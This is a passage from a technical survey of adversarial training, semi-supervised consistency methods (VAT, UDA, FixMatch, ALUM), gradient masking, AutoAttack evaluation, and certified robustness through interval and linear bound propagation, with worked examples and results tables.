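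Equal tuning mostly improved the baseline, which made the benefit of unlabelled images look smaller. An earlier study of the Π-model reported that CIFAR-10 error fell by about 22 points, from 34.85% to 12.36%. With a well-tuned baseline, it fell by about 4 points, from 20.26% to 16.37%. VAT's gain of 6.4 points is therefore more credible than the larger gains in earlier papers on other methods. The 13.13% error does not contradict the 10.55% that Miyato and colleagues reported, because the networks and training procedures differed.

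Oliver and colleagues also matched VAT on CIFAR-10 without unlabelled images. A larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% error from the 4,000 labels alone. The standard network reached 12.09% after pretraining on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and fine-tuning on the 4,000 labels. Removing the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 12.91%. Pretraining on ImageNet failed for SVHN, presumably because ImageNet photographs have too little in common with house numbers.

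Two further findings limit how far the benchmark gains apply in practice. Oliver and colleagues trained on six animal classes and drew some of the unlabelled images from other classes. Using the unlabelled images could then be worse than leaving them out, although the researchers did not retune the methods for this test. Benchmark studies also tend to choose settings using unrealistically many held-out labels. For SVHN they use about 7,000, seven times the number of training labels. Someone with only 1,000 labels could not tune VAT's radius that precisely.

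### Strong augmentation in place of adversarial perturbations

VAT's successors use large random distortions that leave the subject of the image recognisable. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (UDA), Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) kept the structure of VAT's penalty, including the fixed target, but replaced the perturbation with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from an image-editing library. They also ignored images on which the model was unsure and made the remaining targets more confident.

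To isolate the effect of the distortions, they changed only the augmentation:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-10 error, 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring | 10.94% | 5.36% |
| Cutout | 5.43% | 4.42% |
| RandAugment | 4.32% | 4.23% |

The second column comes from ordinary supervised training. With RandAugment, unlabelled images replaced 46,000 labels at a cost of only 0.09 points.

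Xie and colleagues explained this by treating images as points and linking two of them whenever augmentation can turn one into the other. A label can then spread to every image in its linked group. If group i contains a share P_i of the images and there are m randomly chosen labels, the chance that a new image belongs to a group without a label is

$$\sum_i P_i (1-P_i)^m .$$

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and 40 labelled images chosen at random. If augmentation links all the images in each class, the chance that a given class has no labelled image is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. If weaker augmentation leaves 100 equal groups, the chance that a given group has no labelled image is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. The argument assumes that augmentation never changes an image's class and that the classifier spreads each label perfectly to all linked images. Small perturbations like VAT's can only link images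 that are already close together, so they probably leave many more groups.

FixMatch is a simpler successor. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, computed the model's prediction on a slightly shifted or mirrored image. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the label for a strongly distorted version of the same image. They ran FixMatch and its rivals with the same code and the same network:

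| Training method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | not run | 54.26% | 14.01% |
| Mean Teacher | not run | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| UDA | 29.05% | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| FixMatch with RandAugment | 13.81% | 5.07% | 4.26% |

Strong distortion was essential. Replacing it with weak augmentation in a test with 250 labels caused accuracy to peak at 45% and then fall to 12%. *DoubleMatch* (2022), which extends FixMatch, also treats strong augmentation as crucial to the improvement over earlier methods.

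Sohn and colleagues did not rerun VAT, so its 13.13% error is not directly comparable with FixMatch's 4.26%. Mean Teacher's error was 15.87% in the tests by Oliver and colleagues but 9.19% in those by Sohn and colleagues, with the same network design and number of labels. Better training accounts for that 6.7-point difference and might have helped VAT too. Xie and colleagues compared UDA with VAT on one network, and UDA had the lower error at every number of labels. They attributed this to VAT's perturbations, which often contain fine patterns that real images lack, but UDA's treatment of uncertain predictions may explain part of the gap.

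Strong augmentation relies on human knowledge of which changes preserve an image's class. VAT does not need this knowledge, and Sohn and colleagues suggested using adversarial perturbations in place of strong augmentation for other kinds of data.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Such a substitute is useful for text. A model can represent each word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's position and 0 elsewhere, but adding 0.01 to some of the zeros doesn't produce another word. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed the word embeddings, which are shorter lists of numbers that the model learns for each word and in which small changes make sense. They applied both adversarial training and VAT to a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and reported less overfitting and record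 results on several benchmarks.

A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real word, but an attacker has to submit real text. Perturbing embeddings therefore serves mainly as regularisation, and accuracy on unaltered inputs is the natural way to judge it.

Two methods from 2019, *FreeLB* and *SMART*, applied adversarial regularisation to large pre-trained language models. *FreeLB* takes several gradient steps on the embeddings and reuses the computation to train the weights, as "free" adversarial training does for images. *SMART* combines a smoothness penalty with a second term that discourages large updates to the model. Both reported better results on language-understanding benchmarks after fine-tuning, the stage in which a pre-trained model learns a particular task.

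ALUM, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, also works during pre-training. Its objective, with x now standing for the embeddings, has the same form as VAT's:

$$L(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L\bigl(f(x+\delta), f(x)\bigr) .$$

Liu and colleagues limited δ to an L∞ norm of 10⁻⁵ and searched with one gradient step from a random start. They used the model's prediction f(x) as the target because pre-training labels are unreliable. BERT, the language model they started with, learns by guessing hidden words, and several words often fit. They found that pre-training benefited from a strong penalty, so they set α to 10, compared with 1 for fine-tuning.

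Each adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so Liu and colleagues also trained BERT for longer, to match ALUM's total time:

| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% |
| BERT, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% |

The SQuAD scores measure, out of 100, how closely a model's answers to questions about a passage match the reference answers. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. ALUM used standard training for the first 500,000 steps and adversarial training for the rest. Training BERT for the same amount of time removes nearly half of ALUM's 2.3-point gain on SQuAD 1.1, but ALUM still scores higher on all three tests.

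The gains were smaller for RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on about ten times as much text. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pre-training raised the larger RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. Across eight language-understanding tasks, ALUM improved six scores by at most 0.7 points, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.3.

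Liu and colleagues offered two hypotheses for why adversarial training improves accuracy on unaltered text but often reduces it on unaltered images. One is that pre-training uses vast amounts of unlabelled text. The other is that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to natural inputs than perturbed pixels do. They did not test either hypothesis.

### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

In Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with 500,000 extra images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 89.7%.

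Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some problems make such a loss unavoidable. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small.

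Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can shift every weak feature by ε against the label. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a small shift cannot change its sign. The accuracy of the two rules under attack is:

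| L∞ radius ε | Average of weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

At ε = 2η = 0.06, the attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. No clever combination of the features escapes the problem at this radius. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of ordinary inputs, and there the weak ones are nearly always right. A classifier with an error of 0.5% can side with the strong feature in at most a tenth of these cases. But the attack creates the same contradiction in 95% of inputs, and now the strong feature is right. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 9.5%. In general, an ordinary error of at most e limits robust accuracy to

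$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

More data does not help, because the best possible classifier for ordinary inputs depends on the weak features. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) stresses this point and gives a variant in which the best ordinary classifier is 94.4% accurate and a robust one 88.0%. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a broader form of the conflict. A model maximises its accuracy on a fixed distribution by using every predictive correlation, including those that break when conditions change.

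### Whether the loss is inherent in real images

The example of Tsipras and colleagues proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do on photographs. In their example, the attacker can make the weak features of the two classes indistinguishable. In 2020, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured distances in several standard datasets and found that images of different classes were more than twice the usual attack radius apart. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images can therefore exist, although training may still fail to find it.

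Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists, because the training data are limited. In their example, unlabelled data removed most of the loss. If the same is true of real data, extra images should reduce the loss there too, and Carmon and colleagues' results partly support this. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points with the labelled images alone and by 6.7 points with the extra images. Limited data therefore seem to cause a substantial part of the loss, but these experiments do not show whether more data would remove the rest.

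### Separate normalisation for adversarial images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images by using adversarial images as extra training data to reduce overfitting. They blamed batch normalisation for the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over a minibatch. Adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, so when a network trains on both, it estimates averages that suit neither.

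AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. All other weights are shared. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes the attack as running through the adversarial layers. At test time the network uses only the clean layers.

AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, by 0.7 percentage points. The gains were larger on harder test sets, at 6.5 points on ImageNet-C (corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones) and 7.0 points on ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong). With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than a model that had over nine times as many parameters and had trained on an additional 3.5 billion Instagram images.

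The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) contrasts this gain with the clean accuracy usually lost in exchange for robustness. AdvProp's drawback is the extra computation it needs, because every adversarial image requires its own attack. *Fast AdvProp* reports that accuracy dropped severely when AdvProp was limited to 15 passes through the data so that it used no more computation than ordinary training.

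### Conditions that separate gain from loss

The evidence is most direct for the radius, because Miyato and colleagues varied it in VAT and saw accuracy rise and then fall. But no single value of ε separates gain from loss. Goodfellow and colleagues improved clean accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ radius of 0.25, eight times the radius of 8/255 that lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points. A change of 0.25 leaves the useful features of black-and-white digits intact. The loss of accuracy in the example of Tsipras and colleagues also depends on the size of ε relative to the weak features. At ε = 0.01, the classifier that is best on ordinary inputs is also the more robust of the two.

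VAT on CIFAR-10 seems to be an exception, since it lowered test error even though perturbations at its best radius made images nearly unrecognisable. This may be because one power iteration misses the worst perturbation at that distance, which would make the penalty milder than the radius suggests.

The amount of labelled data also matters. According to *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), robustness to attacks may increase accuracy when the training set is small and is likely to decrease it when the set is large. VAT's results fit the claim about small sets. Oliver and colleagues found that it reduced CIFAR-10 error by 6.4 points with 4,000 labels, while Miyato and colleagues found a reduction of 0.9 points with 50,000 labels, though on a different network. AdvProp does not fit the claim about large sets, because it increased accuracy with more than a million labelled images. However, Xie,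 Tan and colleagues found that it worked better on bigger networks, which overfit more easily. The size of the training set relative to the network may therefore predict the effect on accuracy better than the size of the set alone.

VAT, ALUM, AdvProp and the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues all include a loss on clean examples, while the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues uses only altered images. Keeping the clean loss does not guarantee a gain in clean accuracy. TRADES also keeps it, but the published TRADES network had lower clean accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues. The weighting of the terms also matters, because a heavily weighted stability term can outweigh the clean loss.

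## What testing with attacks can and cannot show

Most published robustness figures are adversarial accuracies, which give the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't show that the image is safe, because a different search might still find an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

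### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose someone tests a network on 1,000 images at a fixed radius. An attack breaks 400 of them, including any that the network misclassifies unaltered. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted alteration changes the answer, succeeds for 450 correctly classified images. The remaining 150 are undecided because neither the attack nor the verifier succeeded on them. Adversarial accuracy is therefore 60%, certified accuracy is 45%, and true robust accuracy lies between the two.

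If a stronger attack breaks 50 of the undecided images, the upper bound falls to 55%. If a better verifier then proves another 60 safe, the lower bound rises to 51%, and 40 images remain undecided. Both results tighten the bounds without changing the network. No attack within the perturbation set can break the 450 images first proved safe. A verifier's failure to prove an image safe is not evidence that the image is vulnerable.

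The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks sometimes nearly meet. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an L∞ radius of 0.3. Their attacks lowered its adversarial accuracy from the published 96.38% to 93.96%, so robustness remained undecided for 0.64% of the test set, or 64 digits. For CIFAR-10 at large radii, they noted that certified defences could not yet compete with the empirical robustness of adversarial training.

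A larger test set gives a better estimate of a network's accuracy against a particular attack, but if the attack is weak, that figure is still higher than the network's true adversarial accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called this gap the network's obscurity to the attack. In the example of 1,000 images, the network's obscurity to the first attack is between 0 and 15 percentage points.

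Running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds gives a tighter bound than one attack alone. Two attacks that each break 350 images may break 400 together, because each breaks some images that the other doesn't. Athalye and colleagues recommended this count over reporting only the most successful attack.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves attackers without a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. PGD needs that gradient to find the examples, so it fails, and adversarial accuracy looks high.

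This can happen without any special component. Suppose a two-class network's raw scores are multiplied by 50. The larger score is still the larger, so the network's answers and adversarial examples don't change. But if the true class led by 2 before the scaling, its probability rises from 0.88 to so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so PGD leaves the input where it started.

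Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, but attacks that did not depend on the scale of the scores lowered it to about 40%.

Other defences interfere with the gradient by design. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to a pixel leave the code unchanged, and the rest change it abruptly, so ordinary differentiation gives no useful gradient. The reported accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was 80% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

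Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence by running the network with the real encoding but computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training reached without the encoding. They attributed the shortfall to training against a weaker attack than theirs.

Randomness can mask gradients too. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking over many more random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%.

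They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its alterations still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Enlarging the radius does not make the attack more successful.

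Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Examples made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while its inventors' direct attack lowered it only to 80%.

A defence can show none of the five signs and still obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised this practice in a study of defences that inject random noise into the network.

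### Re-testing published defences

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network's design and weights, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for either, but the claim for one was only 16% accuracy at a radius of 0.015. PGD training reached over 70% at the same radius.

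Researchers responded by testing their own defences more carefully. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives guidelines for doing so, and adaptive attacks became common. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works.

Defences still failed after their inventors began testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been through such tests. All thirteen were substantially less accurate under attack than their papers had reported, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues did not select the defences for having failed, but they did choose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not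 an estimate of the failure rate among all defences.

Some of these failures did not involve masked gradients. One defence trained a separate detector for each class, chose the class whose detector gave the highest score, and rejected images on which every score was low. The inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But an alteration to the image can do this by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the others and repeated the attack for each wrong class. With the defence set to reject 5% of ordinary images, its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%. They considered the defence simple and well tested, and had expected it to withstand attack.

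Another defence deleted random pixels from each image and reconstructed them before classification. Combined with adversarial training, it was 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell to 32%. The same network design reached over 40% with adversarial training alone, so deleting and reconstructing pixels had made the network less robust, probably by weakening the attack used in training.

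PGD training has held up much better. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested it with an attack that estimates the slope by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points, without using the network's gradient. This attack had reduced the accuracy of several other defences to near zero. It left a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network 51% accurate, compared with 47% under a gradient attack, and fooled the network on only 0.2% of images that the gradient attack had missed. This makes serious gradient masking unlikely, though they called the evidence far from conclusive.

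In *Contract And Conquer* (2026), Chistyakova and Pautov still described adversarial training as giving the strongest empirical robustness. They stressed that no empirical defence is guaranteed to withstand new attacks, which they considered a serious concern wherever safety depends on the model.

### AutoAttack

Researchers often overestimated robustness because they chose the attack and its settings themselves. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

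- APGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few steps raise the loss.
- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's output scores but not its gradient.

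The DLR loss prevents the masking caused by large scores. Write z for the raw scores, z_y for the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 50 gives −100/200, which is also −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

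AutoAttack also fixes the number of steps and counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Results from different papers are therefore comparable for the same norm, radius and test images, and nobody can improve a result by choosing weak attack settings.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks whose outputs involve no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the result from a test that needed far more computation.

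Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why the attacks need to differ. Three come from papers published in 2020 by Pang, Chan and Xiao with their respective colleagues, and the fourth is the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The radius is about 8/255, and every figure is an accuracy under attack:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
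|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on the PGD-trained network, but the results for each of the other networks range over more than 50 points. Judged by the cross-entropy attack alone, the network of Pang and colleagues would rank far above the PGD-trained one, even though it has no robustness. The network of Xiao and colleagues uses an activation function designed to destroy gradient information. FAB changed none of this network's correct classifications, and the gradient-free attack succeeded most often.

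A defence may still need a test designed for it. For networks that behave randomly, Croce and Hein had to modify AutoAttack by averaging each gradient over 20 runs, changing Square Attack and leaving out FAB. An attack on a defence that rejects suspicious images also needs a different goal, because it has to avoid rejection as well as cause a wrong answer.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they studied. Similarly, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. Low accuracy under AutoAttack proves that a defence is weak, but high accuracy could mean that all four of its attacks failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

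### VAT's robustness test

Miyato and colleagues included a robustness test in their 2017 paper on virtual adversarial training (VAT). They trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, then used each network to make virtual adversarial examples from the same pictures, with perturbations of various sizes. Both networks then classified both sets of examples.

When the perturbations left the pictures just recognisable to people, the VAT network made far fewer errors than the other network, even on examples made with its own gradients. With larger perturbations, the VAT network changed its answers more often, while the other network kept giving many of the ruined pictures their original labels. Miyato and colleagues considered the VAT network's behaviour more natural.

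The test shows that VAT made predictions more stable in the directions that its search finds. It is much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker, because the test used the same search as training. That search takes a single step, and single-step training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD.

The search also looks for perturbations that change the prediction, whether or not they cause an error, so it can return one that makes the network more confident in a correct answer. The test may therefore have missed errors that the opposite perturbation would have caused in either network.

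Examples made with the network trained without VAT are an even weaker test, because they are designed to fool a different network. Uesato and colleagues showed this in 2018 with an ImageNet defence that cleans each picture with a second network before classifying it. At a radius of 2/255, the defence was 75% accurate on examples made for the classifier without the cleaning step, but 0% accurate when PGD attacked the whole system.

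A more informative test of VAT would run PGD from several random starts, using the true labels and the same L2 limit, and then apply AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues' result for VAT cannot replace this test, because they trained their version against PGD under an L∞ limit.

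## Guarantees from bounding a network's outputs

A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation in the allowed set, and there are far too many to test one at a time. A verifier can instead calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for all of them. If the true class still scores highest in the worst case these bounds allow, no attack within the set can succeed. The verifier never certifies an unsafe input, but it may fail to certify a safe one because the bounds can be wider than the range of outputs the network can produce.

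### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which two research groups applied to neural networks in 2018, computes a range for every number in the network. Each pixel's range runs from ε below its value to ε above it, and each layer turns the ranges it receives into new ones. If c lists the centres of the ranges and r their half-widths, a linear layer with weights W and offsets b gives

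$$c' = Wc + b , \qquad r' = |W|\, r ,$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU function never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

Consider a small network with two inputs,

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) ,$$

for which a positive output is the correct answer. At x = (0.6, 0.2) the output is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With ε = 0.12, the intervals are:

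| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂) | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| f | −0.08 | 0.88 |

IBP's lower limit on f is 0.56 − 0.64 = −0.08, so it cannot certify this input. The input is still safe, because the true minimum of f over the perturbation set is 0.16. Both sums stay positive throughout the set, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and f equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

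The interval calculation goes wrong because it combines the lowest value of one sum with the highest value of the other, which would require x₁ to be 0.48 and 0.72 at the same time. Replacing each sum with a range loses the information that both sums contain the same x₁.

For a classifier with many classes, the verifier bounds the difference between the true class's score and each other class's score. It merges this subtraction into the last layer, which avoids a further loss of information. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network, one with the usual weights and one with their absolute values.

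### Linear bounds

A tighter method tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the example, it writes the two ReLU outputs as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and subtracts them before inserting any ranges. The x₁ terms cancel, and the resulting lower limit, 0.16, is exact.

This works perfectly only while every ReLU is decided, meaning that its input stays on one side of zero. Move the input to (0.3, 0.2) and keep ε at 0.12. The sum x₁ + x₂ now lies between 0.26 and 0.74, but x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.14 and 0.34, so its ReLU is undecided. For an undecided ReLU whose input z runs from l to u, the output satisfies

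$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} .$$

The right-hand side is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's curve. Because the network subtracts this ReLU, the worst case is a large output, and the upper line applies. It comes to 0.708(x₁ − x₂) + 0.099, so

$$f \;\ge\; 0.292\,x_1 + 1.708\,x_2 - 0.099 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.18 and x₂ = 0.08, where it equals 0.09. That is enough to certify the input, although the true minimum is again 0.16. Interval bounds give 0.26 − 0.34 = −0.08, which is too low to certify it.

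Wong and Kolter used this relaxation in 2018. Finding the worst case over the relaxed network is a linear program, and they bounded its optimal value through a related "dual" problem that needs only one backward pass. CROWN, which another group published that year, carries an upper and a lower line back through the layers to the input. For the lower line of an undecided ReLU, it uses slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise.

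The added precision makes the calculation slower. The lines for each layer depend on the ranges of the layers before it, so a full calculation goes back to the input once per layer, and the number of layer-to-layer steps grows with the square of the network's depth. Every unit also needs its own lines.

### Exact verification by branch and bound

A verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting an undecided ReLU into its two cases. In the last example, if x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, f equals 2x₂ and is at least 0.16. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, f equals x₁ + x₂ and is at least 0.26. The smaller bound, 0.16, is the exact minimum of f.

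Branch and bound repeats this step. It splits one ReLU, recomputes the linear bounds in both cases, sets aside every case whose lower limit is positive, and splits the others. Given enough time, it either proves the input safe or finds an adversarial example. But k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every network. Researchers therefore set a time limit for each image and count it as uncertified if the time runs out.

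In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) allowed 1,000 seconds to certify each image. Training one CIFAR-10 network to be easy to certify took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor, and certifying it took about 75 hours. For networks trained with ordinary PGD, they could not certify any of the first ten test images within the limit.

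### Training on an upper bound

Certified training puts the output limits into the training loss. Write m_i for the lower limit on the true class's margin over class i. The cross-entropy loss depends only on these margins and falls as any of them grows, so inserting the lower limits gives

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Bigr) .$$

The true worst-case loss can't exceed this value. Adversarial training approaches the worst case from the other side, because the loss at any altered input that an attack finds is at most the worst-case loss:

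$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

For the small network at (0.6, 0.2), the loss on the unaltered input is log(1 + e^(−0.4)), or 0.513. A gradient attack lowers x₂ to 0.08 and raises the loss to 0.616, which is the true worst case here. The interval loss is 0.734, above the level of ln 2, or 0.693, at which a two-class prediction can change.

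Adversarial training therefore leaves a weakness in place if the attack misses the worst alteration, while certified training with interval limits that are too wide changes the network to remove a weakness it doesn't have.

Interval training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, which is less than multi-step PGD training takes. But it is unstable at the start because the ranges in an untrained network grow from layer to layer. Current methods rescale the initial weights to limit this growth and raise the radius gradually from zero to its final value.

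### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Training with intervals usually gives better networks than training with linear relaxations, even though linear relaxations give tighter upper bounds. Mao and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the shape of the loss. As the weights change, the tighter bounds vary less smoothly, can jump abruptly and are highly sensitive to small changes.

CROWN's lower line for a ReLU can jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose the ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to just over 0.5. The lower line then has slope 1, and its lowest value is −0.5. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end to just under 0.5, the slope becomes 0 and the lowest value becomes 0. The gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect this 0.5 change in the bound. Interval limits always change continuously with the weights.

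The rule has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final output, and training with it takes about twice as much computation as training with intervals alone. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 57.11% for CROWN-IBP, compared with 55.99% for intervals alone. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 32.59%, compared with 35.28% for intervals alone.

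### Why interval training over-regularises

A network of one linear layer has no overestimate. Its margin falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁ in the worst case, as in logistic regression, and the interval calculation gives the same value. The excess appears with the second layer. When all the ReLUs are active, a network with weight tables W₁ and W₂ and a single output has these half-widths:

$$\text{true: } \varepsilon\,\|W_2 W_1\|_1 , \qquad \text{interval: } \varepsilon\,\||W_2|\,|W_1|\|_1 .$$

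In the small network at (0.6, 0.2), W₂W₁ is (0, 2), because the two paths from x₁ to the output cancel. The product of the absolute values, |W₂||W₁|, is (2, 2). The true half-width of the output range is therefore 0.24, while interval bounds give 0.48.

The interval loss penalises the network for both paths, even though they cancel to make the output insensitive to x₁. Training can reduce this penalty only by shrinking weights or giving up cancellation, and both restrict the functions the network can represent. These restrictions lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network's accuracy fell from 91.27% with ordinary training to 67.49% with interval training at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

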